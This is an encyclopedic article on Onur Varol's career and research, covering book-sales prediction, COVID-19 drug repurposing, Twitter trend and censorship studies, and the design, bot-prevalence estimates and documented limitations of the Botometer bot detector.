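# Onur Varol: career and research from Indiana University to Sabancı University

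## Who is Onur Varol, and what path has his career taken?

Onur Varol is a computer scientist at Sabancı University in Istanbul who studies behaviour and manipulation on social media. He is an assistant professor in the Faculty of Engineering and Natural Sciences and leads a research group there, the VIRAL Lab (or VRL Lab, pronounced the same way). As a doctoral student at Indiana University, he helped build Botometer, a tool that scores how automated a Twitter account looks. Before moving to Sabancı, he was a postdoctoral researcher at Northeastern University in Boston, where he studied topics including book sales and drugs for COVID-19.

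A social bot is a social media account that software controls, at least in part. In an interview for Sabancı University's *How Are We Manipulated on Social Networks?*, Varol uses automation to distinguish bots from trolls, which he describes as accounts that people run for a specific purpose, sometimes with a little automation. Research on such accounts belongs to computational social science, which Rutgers' *Computational Social Science Lab* describes as combining computer science tools with the theories and methods of the social sciences. The field grew because digital records had become too large for the older methods. It draws heavily on network science, which represents a system as nodes and the links between them (such as people and their friendships, or proteins and the bonds between them) and studies how much the pattern of links explains.

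### From proteins to social media

Varol studied electronic engineering at Istanbul Technical University and graduated with a second degree in physics engineering. According to Sabancı University, his work at Istanbul Technical University covered mobile robots, image processing and the control of robots through EEG, the recording of the brain's electrical activity. The earliest paper that Exaly (2024), a bibliographic database, lists for him is from 2011 and is about a test bed for cognitive radio, a technology that lets radios search for unused frequencies.

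Varol worked on biophysics during his master's degree in computer science at Koç University. He studied proteins as complex systems, whose overall behaviour arises from the interactions of many parts. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids that vibrates in collective patterns called modes. Many proteins also show allosteric effects, in which a molecule attaches at one site and changes the protein's behaviour at a distant site, so the structure in between has to transmit the effect. Varol's articles used the coupling between modes to look for the amino acids that matter most to a protein's function. One of them, from 2014, deals with myosin II, a protein that drives muscle contraction. By then he was already publishing research about Twitter.

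Varol moved from studying proteins to studying Twitter, two systems that researchers can draw as networks. They can ask which amino acids pass on a disturbance, and likewise which accounts pass on a message. The similarity is limited because no equation of motion governs Twitter users, and Varol's social media research relies far more on machine learning than on physics. In a talk at Northeastern, *Studying Individuals and Groups using Online Data*, Varol (2017) described the aims of modelling individuals to describe the intentions behind their actions and studying groups to characterise their collective behaviour.

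He was still a doctoral candidate in the complex systems track of Indiana's informatics programme when he gave that talk in March 2017, and he completed the doctorate the same year. His dissertation was on manipulation campaigns and social bots, and Indiana University gave it a Distinguished Ph.D. Dissertation Award in 2018. In 2015 he was on the team that came third in a bot detection contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

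His supervisor was Filippo Menczer, a professor of informatics and computer science. Menczer directs Indiana's Observatory on Social Media, holds a courtesy appointment in physics, and leads a group that models how information and misinformation spread through social networks. Alessandro Flammini, another Indiana professor, and Emilio Ferrara, then a postdoctoral researcher there, co-wrote papers with Varol on bots and promoted campaigns. Ferrara (2015) described the group's starting point in *Manipulation and abuse on social media*, writing that the data that let researchers study online behaviour at scale also let them study the dangers of mass adoption of these platforms. Clayton Davis, a fellow doctoral student, was first author of the 2016 paper that presented Botometer under its original name, BotOrNot. Kai-Cheng Yang joined Menczer's group later and led work on newer versions of the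 detector, with Varol as co-author.

### Predicting which books will sell

At Northeastern, Varol joined the Center for Complex Network Research, which the physicist Albert-László Barabási directs. A paper from 2019 lists the center as his affiliation. Barabási is among the founders of modern network science, and some of his group's work tries to quantify performance and success. In this work, performance means what a person or product does, and success means how other people respond to it. For example, a novel's prose is part of its performance, while its sales are part of its success. Researchers can measure success using data such as copies sold, citations and visits to a Wikipedia page, which lets them ask how much of it was predictable.

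The group had already found that most bestsellers reach their sales peak within ten weeks of release and then decline slowly, along a curve that a single formula describes. According to Northeastern University's *Scientists decode what makes a New York Times bestseller*, the researchers first developed the formula to predict scholarly success from citations and then found that it also fitted books. Its drawback for publishers was that it needed about 25 weeks of sales figures, and by then most books have passed their peak.

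Varol was third author of *Success in books* (Wang, Yucesoy and colleagues, 2019), an attempt to predict a book's first-year sales before publication. The researchers started from US sales records for 170,927 hardcovers published between 2008 and 2015, and tested their method on 9,702 titles from 2015. For each book, they used the author's previous sales and Wikipedia page visits, along with the book's genre, month of publication and the topics in the publisher's description. They also used the range of sales reached by earlier titles from the same imprint (the brand within a publishing house that issues the book).

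Book sales are hard to predict because a very few titles sell enormously and most sell little. A standard regression has few bestsellers to learn from and underestimates their sales, although these are the books publishers most want to identify. The researchers used a method they named Learning to Place, which replaces the question of how many copies a book will sell with many easier questions.

The method trains on pairs of books. It joins the two books' lists of features into one and labels the pair 1 if the first book sold more and −1 if it sold less. A random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, learns to predict that label from the joined list. To estimate a new book's sales, the program compares it with every book in the training set. Each comparison adds a vote to every part of the sales scale that is consistent with its result. Suppose the training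 set held only three books, with sales of 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000, and the classifier predicted that the new book would outsell the first two but not the last. The interval between 5,000 and 20,000 would get all three votes, more than any other, so the estimate would be the middle of that interval. The voting also settles contradictions between comparisons, since the classifier sometimes ranks A above B, B above C and C above A.

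The researchers compared the method with three common alternatives on two measures. The first was AUC, which here measures how well each method ranks high sellers above low sellers; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second was the typical error, on a logarithmic scale, for the top fifth of books by sales.

| Method | AUC, fiction | AUC, nonfiction | Error on high sellers, fiction | Error on high sellers, nonfiction |
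|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Linear regression | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Neural network | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Learning to Place | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

Learning to Place performed best in every comparison, but its lead over a simple neural network is small. For high-selling fiction, their errors differed by 0.04, while results varied by about 0.13 across parts of the data. The improvement over linear regression on high sellers is more convincing.

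The imprint was the most informative group of features in every genre, ahead of the author's earlier sales and public visibility. Genre, topic and month of publication added little. Publishers choose manuscripts as well as advertise them, and the researchers recognise that the data cannot separate good selection from good marketing, so the result does not show that a famous imprint makes a book sell.

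The model's accuracy varied widely between books. It predicted about 96,000 copies for Danielle Steel's *Precious Gifts*, which sold about 110,000. It predicted about 1,500 for *The Girl on the Train*, whose author had no earlier sales under that name in the genre, and the book sold 1.3 million. It overestimated Linda Lael Miller's *The Marriage Season*, predicting 14,000 copies when the book sold about 110. None of the model's features measured whether readers would enjoy the text. Some misses came from errors in the records, such as a 2004 novel that the database listed as new in 2015.

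Varol, Xindi Wang, Burcu Yucesoy and Tina Eliassi-Rad designed the study's algorithm and ran its experiments. Varol, Wang and Eliassi-Rad also described the method in a separate technical paper the same year.

### Old drugs against a new virus

Barabási's group also works on network medicine, which studies disease as a disturbance in the network of interactions between proteins in human cells. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, the group looked for treatments among drugs that doctors already prescribed for other conditions, because an approved drug could go into trials quickly, while a new one usually takes a decade or more to develop.

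Morselli Gysi, do Valle and colleagues published *Network medicine framework for identifying drug-repurposing opportunities for COVID-19* in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, in 2021. They began with 332 human proteins that the virus's proteins bind to, and located them on a map of roughly 18,500 human proteins and 330,000 interactions. Of the 332, 208 formed one connected cluster, somewhat larger than expected by chance. The cluster did not overlap with the proteins behind any of 299 other diseases, so the researchers had to search across all drugs rather than only those used for one related disease.

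The team ranked 6,340 drugs by three methods. The first measured the distance on the map between the proteins a drug acts on and the proteins the virus binds. The second, based on diffusion, compared how influence would spread across the map from each of these two sets. The third, a neural network, placed drugs, proteins and diseases as points in a common space, where nearness suggests a possible treatment. Variants of the three methods produced twelve ranked lists, and the lists from different methods had little in common. The team froze all twelve on 15 April 2020, before the laboratory tests, so that nobody could adjust a prediction to fit a result.

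The laboratory then tested 918 of the drugs on kidney cells from African green monkeys. The drugs were selected because they were available and had predictions from nearly all the lists, regardless of rank. The cells received a drug and then the virus. Of the drugs tested, 806 had no detectable effect on infection and 35 poisoned the cells. The other 77 gave positive results, with a strong effect for 37 and a weak effect for 40.

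The individual lists were poor to mediocre predictors of these results. The best, based on distance, had an AUC of 0.63. The neural network had a much higher AUC, 0.73 to 0.76, but on a different task, predicting which drugs were already in clinical trials for COVID-19. That score measures agreement with medical opinion in April 2020, when more than a third of registered trials concerned hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine. It gives little indication of whether a drug works.

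Since no list was reliably best, the team merged them. The ideal merged ranking would disagree with the twelve lists on as few pairs of drugs as possible, but a computer cannot find it in reasonable time for a long list, so the researchers tried several approximations. One, CRank, matched or beat the best single lists on each set of test data. Its top 100 contained nine drugs that had worked in the monkey cells. Morselli Gysi and colleagues compared this 9% hit rate with the 0.8% found in an earlier, unguided screen of 12,000 compounds. That comparison makes the ranking look better than it is, because the hit rate was already 8.4% among all 918 drugs in their own screen, which they had chosen without regard to rank. The results were better in a smaller trial, for which a physician-scientist removed toxic drugs and near-duplicates from the top tenth of the merged list and arrived at 74 candidates.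 Of these, 21 had an effect, though the trial used higher doses, which may account for part of the improvement.

The last test used human cells. Of the thirteen drugs in CRank's top 200 that had worked in monkey cells, the team retested eleven, leaving out chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, which others had tested repeatedly. Six of the eleven reduced infection. Auranofin (an arthritis drug), azelastine (an antihistamine), digoxin (a heart drug) and vinblastine had very strong effects, fluvastatin had a weaker one, and methotrexate worked only at the highest concentration. The published success rate of 62% corresponds to eight of thirteen, so it apparently counts the two drugs that were not retested as successes. Northeastern University's *Existing drugs may hold the key to curing COVID‑19* (2021) announced "four strong contenders" for treatment. This was optimistic, because the results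 came from cell cultures, and chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine had also stopped the virus in cultured cells but not in patients.

The more lasting finding may be how the drugs work. Of the 77 drugs that worked in monkey cells, 76 do not act on any protein that the virus binds. They seem to work indirectly, by disturbing the part of the protein network that the virus depends on, so a search for molecules that fit the viral targets would have missed them. This resembles the allosteric effects Varol had studied at Koç, though those act within a single protein rather than across a network of thousands.

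Varol was sixth of eleven authors on the article by Morselli Gysi and colleagues. Its contribution statement lists him among those who performed the research, analysed the data and wrote the paper, but does not specify which analyses were his. It credits Barabási, Joseph Loscalzo and Robert Davey with the design.

The article, published in April 2021, listed him at both Northeastern and Sabancı University. At Sabancı he made social media his main subject again and led his own laboratory. The Turkish Science Academy gave him its young scientist award (BAGEP) in 2022. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body that studies threats to the world's information systems, lists him as an assistant professor and the laboratory's principal investigator.

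## What did he do in his doctoral research at Indiana?

In his dissertation, *Analyzing Social Big Data to Study Online Discourse and Its Manipulation* (2017), Varol first examines how conversations spread on Twitter and who shapes them. He then examines two ways of manipulating them, promotion campaigns and social bots. He did most of the research with collaborators.

### Trends, censorship and the Gezi protests

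Twitter listed hashtags and phrases that were popular in a city or country at a given moment as "trends". In *Traveling Trends*, Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2013) recorded the top ten trends in 63 US locations every ten minutes for 50 days, collecting 11,402 trends. They grouped the cities by the share of trends that each pair had in common. Three of the groups roughly corresponded to the East Coast, the Midwest and the Southwest. The fourth consisted of 17 metropolitan areas across the country, 16 of which were among the 20 busiest centres of air traffic.

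The researchers also counted how often each city picked up a national trend before the rest of the country. Eleven cities were trendsetters, with Seattle, Los Angeles and Atlanta at the top. Ferrara and colleagues suggested that trends might travel with airline passengers, as infections do, but they did not test the idea. The eleven cities also match air traffic only loosely, since they do not include Chicago, one of the largest hubs.

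Varol also studied censorship, examining 100,000 censored tweets from 2013 to 2015. His dissertation concludes that government-ordered censorship was ineffective and even correlated with rising popularity. That correlation may exist because governments are more likely to censor what is already spreading.

In *Evolution of Online User Behavior During a Social Upheaval*, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2014) analysed 2.36 million tweets about the Gezi protests by about 856,000 users. The protests began in Istanbul in May 2013, when 50 to 100 environmental activists occupied a park to stop the government from building on it, and spread to cities across Türkiye after police attacked the camp. The researchers sorted users by two ratios: followers to accounts followed, and retweets made to retweets received. Users who were retweeted more than they retweeted others counted as influential, and those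 among them with few followers relative to the number of accounts they followed were called "hidden influentials". Of the remaining users, those with a large audience were classed as rebroadcasters and the rest as common users.

Over the 27 days of data, the rebroadcasters and common users shrank as a share of the conversation. Varol and colleagues concluded that influence had spread to more people and that the discussion had become more democratic. Part of the change could also have come from casual participants losing interest and leaving these two groups. They also found that users reacted quickly to offline events. When Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called the protesters *çapulcu* (marauders) on 2 June, many of them put the word in their screen names.

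### Telling promoted trends from organic ones

Advertisers could pay Twitter to display a hashtag at the top of its list of trends. In *Early Detection of Promoted Campaigns on Social Media*, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) used these advertisements as a stand-in for covert campaigns, because Twitter's labels identified them reliably. The data, all from early 2013, covered 75 promoted trends and 852 organic ones, which had become popular without payment. The number of tweets per hour distinguished the two kinds poorly, since both could show the same sudden burst.

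The system therefore tracked 487 features of each hashtag's tweets over time, including who posted them, how they spread, and their timing, wording and emotional tone. It computed each feature over a six-hour window, then moved the window forward by 20 minutes and computed it again. The classifier received 35 consecutive values of each feature, covering a little over 17 hours. The researchers kept only the features that most improved the results, usually fewer than ten.

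To classify a new trend, the system looked for labelled trends whose series had a similar shape. If it had compared the series hour by hour, two identical bursts would have looked different whenever one came slightly later. Dynamic time warping avoids this by stretching or compressing the time axis until the two series match as well as possible. The system first averaged each series down to seven values. The cost of matching value *t* in one series with value *t′* in the other, written M(*t*, *t′*), is the square of their difference. The lowest total cost of matching the two series up to that point is

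γ(*t*, *t′*) = M(*t*, *t′*) + min{γ(*t*−1, *t′*−1), γ(*t*−1, *t′*), γ(*t*, *t′*−1)}

The three terms in the brackets correspond to the three ways to reach the pair, which are advancing in both series, in only the first, or in only the second. The total at the end of both series is the distance between them. For each feature, the system found the five labelled trends closest to the new trend and calculated the share that were promoted. If three of the five were promoted, the new trend scored 0.6 on that feature. Its final score was the average over all the features.

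The system had an AUC of 0.75 at the moment a hashtag started trending, and above 0.95 with data from after that moment. Early detection was harder because only about 15% of the tweets about a promoted hashtag were posted before it started trending. A simpler method without time warping was about as accurate, but it did much worse when the researchers randomly shifted the time series to simulate a campaign with an unknown starting point.

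An AUC of 0.75 would have been low for practical use, because organic trends were so much more common than promoted ones. A detector that caught half of the promoted trends and wrongly flagged 15% of the organic ones would have produced about 38 correct alerts and 128 false ones. But some of the system's false alarms were arguably correct. It flagged #madmen and #watchsuitstonight, which Twitter listed as organic but which had been advertised on television and radio. Because the promoted trends were advertisements, the results don't show whether the method would work on campaigns that try to hide.

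### "The Rise of Social Bots"

In *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014), Ferrara, Varol and colleagues reviewed what researchers knew about bots and how to detect them. *Communications of the ACM* published the article in 2016. The article's main argument is that bots are dangerous because they can make an idea look popular. People take popularity as a sign of endorsement, so a bot campaign can influence them whether or not its message is true.

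Varol and his coauthors accept that many bots are harmless or useful, such as those that post news feeds. Their examples of harm include bots that spread links to fake news before the 2010 US midterm elections. In another case, bots created the appearance of a lively discussion about a small company called Cynk. Trading programs reacted to it, and the company's market value rose 200-fold, to $5 billion. They also cite the brief stock market crash of April 2013, which followed a false report of an attack on the White House. This example supports their argument less well, because the report came from hackers who had taken over the Associated Press account, not from a social bot.

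Ferrara and colleagues divided detection methods into three families and found weaknesses in each:

- Network methods look for tight clusters of fake accounts, on the assumption that real users avoid strangers. In one experiment on Facebook, however, more than 20% of real users accepted friend requests from anyone, and more than 60% accepted them from an account with which they shared a contact.
- Crowdsourcing asks people to judge profiles. Majority votes were accurate, with almost no real users mistaken for bots, but the method is expensive on a large platform and exposes personal data to outside workers.
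- Feature-based methods train a classifier on examples of bots and humans. They can miss new kinds of bots, and in 2014 they could not detect accounts that mixed human and automated activity.

Varol and his co-authors expected an arms race like the one over email spam, in which each improvement in detection leads to better-disguised bots. They also wrote that nobody knew how many bots there were. They defined a social bot as a program that produces content and interacts with people while trying to imitate and perhaps change their behaviour. Later research adopted this definition, and the 2022 study *Measuring user engagement with low credibility media sources* uses it word for word.

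### How BotOrNot scored an account

The Indiana group released a feature-based bot detector, BotOrNot, in May 2014. According to Ferrara and colleagues, it was the first bot detector for Twitter with a public website. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) described how it worked.

A user entered the name of a Twitter account, and the service requested up to 200 of the account's latest tweets and up to 100 of the latest tweets by others that mentioned it. The group set these limits for speed. The requests went through Twitter's API, the interface that lets programs collect data from the platform.

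The server then turned this material into more than 1,000 numbers, or features, in six classes. User features came from the profile and included the account's language and creation date. Friend features described the accounts it interacted with, network features described how messages passed between them, and timing features described the pattern of its posts over time. Content features covered grammar, and sentiment features covered emotional tone. The total is high partly because one measurement can produce many features. The gaps between an account's tweets, for instance, yielded eight, including the average, longest and shortest gaps and a measure of how irregular they were.

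Finally, BotOrNot fed the features into a random forest, a set of decision trees that each classify the account as a bot or a human. The bot score is in essence the share of trees that classify it as a bot, so 81 out of 100 trees would give a score of 0.81. BotOrNot had seven such classifiers. One used all the features and produced the overall score, and each of the others used a single class of features. A user could therefore see, for example, that an account's timing looked automated but its language did not.

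The random forest was trained on about 15,000 bots and 16,000 human accounts. A team at Texas A&M University had caught the bots with a honeypot, a set of Twitter accounts that posted gibberish. A person would have no reason to follow them, so their followers were probably bots. On these data, BotOrNot had an AUC of 0.95. Davis and colleagues warned that this figure probably overestimated its performance in 2016, because the bots in the training data were years old.

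People used the service about 18,000 times in its first eight months. In December 2015 the group opened an API so researchers could check many accounts automatically, and it handled more than 540,000 requests in the following month. When the tool became Botometer, the group increased the number of features to 1,150, according to *Its All in a Name* (2018).

Varol contributed substantially to this work, but the publications do not describe his part in detail. The 2016 paper notes that he and Davis contributed equally, and a later paper by the group credits Davis with developing the Botometer API. Varol was first author of the 2017 paper that presented the version with 1,150 features.

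### The DARPA challenge

In February and March 2015, DARPA held a four-week contest to find "influence bots", which try to shape opinion on a particular topic. *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) describes the task and the best teams' methods. The data came from an earlier competition in which teams had run bots on Twitter among opponents of vaccination. The organisers replayed the recorded activity, with 7,038 accounts and about 4.1 million tweets, in a simulated Twitter. Six teams had to find the pro-vaccination bots without knowing that there were 39. They gained a point for each bot and lost a quarter of a point for each wrong guess. A team that found all the bots also gained a point for each day left in the contest.

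| Team | Bots found | Wrong guesses | Days left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentimetrix | 39 | 1 | 12 | 50.75 |
| University of Southern California | 39 | 0 | 6 | 45 |
| Indiana and Michigan | 39 | 7 | 6 | 43.25 |
| IBM | 39 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Boston Fusion | 39 | 9 | 5 | 41.75 |
| Georgia Tech | 38 | 56 | 0 | 24 |

The joint team from Indiana and the University of Michigan came third, a quarter of a point ahead of IBM. The team first looked for suspicious signs, such as stock photographs in profiles, then searched for accounts that resembled the bots it had already found. It also ran several classifiers and gave more weight to those whose predictions proved correct. Varol is an additional author of the paper, which does not describe his individual role.

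The top three teams all found that machine learning was not enough without human judgement, because they had too few training examples. The organisers also told them immediately whether each guess was right, an advantage they would not have had on a real platform.

### The estimate that 9–15% of accounts were bots

In *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017), Varol, Ferrara and colleagues applied the detector to a much larger population. They monitored a stream of about 10% of public tweets for three months from October 2015. From this stream, they selected accounts whose profiles indicated that they used English and that had posted at least 200 tweets in total and at least 90 during the three months, or about one a day. This left about 14 million accounts.

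The researchers suspected that the honeypot bots no longer resembled the bots on Twitter, so they collected new examples. They scored all the accounts with the existing detector, divided the scores into ten equal bands and drew 300 accounts at random from each. Four volunteers helped them label these 3,000 accounts as human, bot or undecided, and they discarded the undecided ones. The labellers saw examples of human and bot accounts but had no fixed rules. Two people judging the same account agreed 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.41.

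The new accounts were harder to classify:

| Training data | Test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Honeypot | 0.95 |
| Honeypot | Newly labelled | 0.85 |
| Newly labelled | Newly labelled | 0.89 |
| Both | Both | 0.94 |

The honeypot bots mostly had scores of around 0.9, while the newer bots clustered around 0.6, much closer to those of humans. For each model, the researchers chose the score threshold that classified the most labelled accounts correctly, then counted how many of the 14 million accounts scored above it. The model trained only on honeypot data gave an estimate of 9% bots. Training on the newly labelled accounts raised the estimate to as much as 15%, and mixtures of the two sets gave results in between.

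The range of 9–15% therefore reflects how much the estimate varied with what the detector was trained to classify as a bot, not a margin of error around a single estimate. It covers only active accounts that used English, so it is not directly comparable with Twitter's own 2014 estimate of 5–8.5% of its users.

Varol and colleagues argued that even 15% might be too low, because the best-disguised bots could have fooled the labellers. The detector also made errors in the other direction, tending to give high scores to people who tweeted in several languages, very active users and organisations. Its overall accuracy, adjusted to the mix of scores among the 14 million accounts, was 86%, so it misclassified about one account in seven, roughly as many as the highest estimate of the number of bots. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*,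 later argued that studies based on the tool had measured only false positives.

The researchers also found that humans mostly followed other humans and were more likely than bots to follow back their followers. They identified three main groups of bots: spammers, self-promoters and accounts that automatically reposted material from services such as YouTube and Instagram. Some accounts in the last group probably belonged to real people who had stopped using Twitter but left their apps connected, and so weren't trying to manipulate anyone.

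### Bots and low-credibility articles

The group next used Botometer to study how bots spread misinformation. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018), with Varol as third author, appeared in *Nature Communications* after a preprint with the same title (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017). The researchers collected every public tweet that linked to any of 120 websites that journalists and fact-checkers had listed as unreliable. Between May 2016 and March 2017, a period that included the US presidential election, they found 13.6 million such tweets, linking to about 390,000 articles. They could work at this scale because they judged websites rather than individual articles. When they checked a sample of the articles, they could verify fewer than 15% of them.

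They then ran Botometer on a random sample of 915 accounts that had shared at least one of the articles and counted any account with a score above 0.5 as a bot. Only 6% were bots, but they posted 31% of the tweets linking to the articles. Among the accounts that shared the most, 33% were bots. The researchers tested whether Botometer gave higher scores to more active accounts and found no such relationship. The 31% figure is imprecise, though, because 6% of the sample is only about 55 accounts, and a few very prolific ones could change it considerably.

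Bots were most active in the first seconds after an article appeared on Twitter, and they often mentioned users with many followers. One account sent Donald Trump the same false claim about illegal voting 19 times. People retweeted bots about as much as they retweeted other people. Shao and colleagues inferred that bots help articles go viral, but the data show only that bots were active early, and the articles might have spread without them.

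The researchers also gauged roughly how much the bots mattered. They removed accounts one by one from the network of 630,000 that had retweeted the articles before the election, to see how many articles would still have circulated. The most effective strategy was to remove the most influential accounts, few of which were likely to be bots. Removing the accounts with the highest bot scores was the second most effective. Results elsewhere have varied, and *Measuring user engagement with low credibility media sources* cites studies of other debates in which bots were clearly present but had a limited effect.

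## How reliable are bot detection and bot counts, and what does Varol say about them?

### Checking flagged accounts by hand

Researchers have used Botometer to count bots in debates about elections, vaccines and climate change, but few have shared the lists of accounts behind their totals. Gallwitz and Kreil asked several research teams for their lists, and only one sent theirs. For another study, they rebuilt the list themselves. They then went through a sample of the accounts that Botometer had flagged in each study, looking for odd timing patterns, posts sent by software and other signs of automation.

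Gallwitz and Kreil repeated a study by Keller and Klinger, which had reported that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of seven German parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign, up from 7.1% before it. In May 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil scored the 521,991 followers who had tweeted at least once, and 51.8% counted as bots at the same threshold, 0.76. They sorted the flagged accounts by score, checked every 2,500th, and found no bots in this sample of 109. More than a fifth of the sample had tweeted only once, and Gallwitz and Kreil found that any new account with a single tweet received a score close to the maximum. Others had been silent for months or years, and six had posted through a game app.

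The followers are unlikely to have changed that much in 20 months. A different version of the tool may explain the change. *Botometer 101* (2022), a tutorial for users, cautions that results from different versions are usually not comparable.

Gallwitz and Kreil received the list from Dunn and colleagues, who had studied tweets critical of vaccines and counted 197,971 of about 5.1 million accounts as bots. They took every 1,500th account counted as a bot and could examine 121. Of those, 116 showed no automation. The other five used some, but none spread criticism of vaccines. Botometer had flagged paediatricians, a former director at the World Health Organization and at least two users who had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick dog. The appeal was in the data because it contained the word "vaccinations".

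Gallwitz and Kreil also cite two teams that checked their own data. He et al. examined 500 accounts from the debate about masks and found no bots, though Botometer had flagged 29. Poddar et al. found that only one of 68 accounts Botometer had flagged was automated.

These results discredit the two bot counts, but they are weaker evidence for Gallwitz and Kreil's larger claim that nobody has yet produced a credible example of a malicious social bot. If the 109 accounts are treated as a random sample, finding no bots among them is compatible with bots making up 2.7% of the flagged followers, or about 7,300 accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil's best guess was zero. They also examined only accounts with high scores, and a well-disguised bot might have fooled them. Varol and colleagues had the same worry about their own labellers in 2017. But anyone could explain away a false alarm by calling the account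 a well-disguised bot, so this possibility does not make the counts reliable.

Another way to test a detector is to run it on accounts already known to be human or automated. In April 2018, Botometer gave 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter a score above 0.5. A year later, Gallwitz and Kreil found that it flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa, and missed 61% of the bots in a public collection called Botwiki. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) ran a more systematic test on five datasets of verified humans and bots. Botometer had been trained on some of these accounts, which should have made the test easier. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser still found the scores imprecise, and concluded that most studies using the tool count many humans as bots and many bots as humans.

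### Why accuracy falls on unfamiliar accounts

Botometer did well on its own test data, with an AUC of about 0.95. Walsh, in *Study finds bot detection software isn’t as accurate as it seems*, describes how Chris Hays, Zachary Schutzman and two colleagues at MIT came to distrust such high scores. They wanted to remove bots from a study of harmful information, so they downloaded a set of labelled accounts from Indiana University's repository and trained an ordinary machine learning model on it. The model was 99% accurate, so they assumed they had made a mistake. They then got a similar result with a second dataset.

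Each model was accurate only on the dataset it was trained on. On another dataset, some did little better than guessing. For many of the datasets, a very simple rule, such as whether an account had ever liked a tweet, worked about as well as a complex model. Such a rule probably reflects how researchers collected the accounts more than how bots behave. Schutzman blamed researchers' habit of collecting accounts for one narrow purpose and then reusing them for general bot detection. The MIT team assumed the datasets' labels were correct, so any wrong labels would make the models even less accurate than the team found. The experiments apply to Botometer only indirectly, because it learns from several datasets at once.

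Gallwitz and Kreil dispute the labels used to train the first Botometer. The largest group of accounts labeled as bots had been caught with honeypots, but the team that caught them had called them "content polluters" and had not claimed that software ran them.

Varol and his former colleagues accept much of this. In *Social Bots*, a 2024 handbook chapter for social scientists, Yang, Varol and colleagues write that accuracy declines when accounts differ from those in the training data, for example because they use another language or behave in a new way. They reproduce a 2020 experiment in which the Indiana group trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another. Many of the AUCs were low, and some were below 0.5, which is worse than chance. The group took this as a sign that some datasets contradicted each other about what a bot looks like.

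Version 3 of Botometer added newer kinds of bots to the training data. Version 4, from 2020, trains one random forest to recognise humans and a separate one for each kind of bot, instead of having a single classifier learn all the patterns together. Human accounts resemble one another more than bots do, and different kinds of bots have different distinguishing features. Spambots that promote products use many adjectives, bots that attack or support politicians stand out by the emotional tone of their tweets, and fake followers follow far more accounts than follow them.

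Each of these classifiers gives the account a score between 0 and 1. A low score from the human classifier strongly suggests a human, so the program subtracts that score from 1 before comparing it with the others. It then picks the classifier with the highest number and bases the final score on that classifier's original score. For example, if the human classifier gives 0.3, the spambot classifier 0.4 and the fake-follower classifier 0.8, the program compares 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8 and bases the final score on the fake-follower classifier's 0.8. If the fake-follower classifier had given 0.6, the program would have used the human classifier's 0.3 instead. The user also sees the separate scores, which show which kind of bot the account most resembles.

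CNetS, the Indiana research center, announced in *Botometer V4* that the new design handled unfamiliar accounts better than the previous one. The group also dropped the honeypot accounts from the training data and added politicians and new bots that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had collected. This answers part of the complaint about labels, but adding accounts that a detector has misclassified does not show that it will do better on new ones. Botometer's error rate for members of Congress had already fallen from 47% to 0.4% by May 2019, and Gallwitz and Kreil suspected that the group had simply added these politicians to the training data. In May 2022, with version 4 in use, the US president's official account still scored 3.8 out of 5.

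The chapter's practical advice is a better answer to the critics. Yang and colleagues recommend that researchers label some accounts from the population they are studying and train a classifier on them. Where that is too expensive, they suggest using an existing tool and comparing the full distribution of scores between two groups instead of counting the accounts above a threshold. They advise researchers who must sort accounts into bots and humans to repeat the analysis with several thresholds.

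Labelling a local sample would have exposed the errors in both studies that Gallwitz and Kreil checked. Comparing distributions is less reliable because it works only if the detector makes similar errors in both groups. For example, a party with many dormant followers could appear to have more bots than its rival. Some of the group's earlier work also conflicts with this advice, including the 2018 study of low-credibility articles, which treated every account scoring above 0.5 as a bot.

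### Why a bot score is not a probability

The early bot score was the share of decision trees that classified an account as a bot, but Yang and colleagues found that users very often took a score of 0.8 to mean that 80% of accounts with that score were bots. Later versions display scores from 0 to 5 to discourage this interpretation.

Version 3 also began to calibrate the scores. It fits a curve that converts the trees' vote into the share of bots among training accounts with similar votes. The order of the accounts stays the same. The result is a probability, but only for a population with the same mix of bots and humans as the training data, and bots are much rarer on Twitter. The group therefore added another number, the complete automation probability, which uses Bayes' rule to take their rarity into account:

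P(bot | S) = P(bot) × P(S | bot) / [P(bot) × P(S | bot) + P(human) × P(S | human)]

Here S is the account's score. P(S | bot) is how often bots get that score, and P(S | human) is how often humans do. P(bot), the prior, is the probability that an account is a bot before anyone looks at its score. Version 3 set it at 15%, the top of the range Varol and colleagues estimated in 2017.

Suppose a certain score is four times as likely for a bot as for a human. Multiplying the prior of 0.15 by four gives 0.60 for bots, compared with 0.85 for humans. The probability that an account with this score is a bot is then 0.60/(0.60 + 0.85), or about 41%, so the account is more likely to belong to a human. With a prior of 50%, the same score would mean an 80% chance of a bot, and with a prior of 5%, only about 17%.

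Gallwitz and Kreil's theoretical objection to bot counts rests on this dependence on the prior. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible flags an account when it is more likely to be a bot than not. It would flag the account in the example with a prior of 50% but not with a prior of 15%. But the prior is the prevalence of bots, which is what the researchers are trying to measure. Choosing a threshold amounts to choosing a prior, so researchers who expect many bots can set a low threshold and then count many. The complete automation probability is also circular, because its 15% prior came from an earlier version of Botometer.

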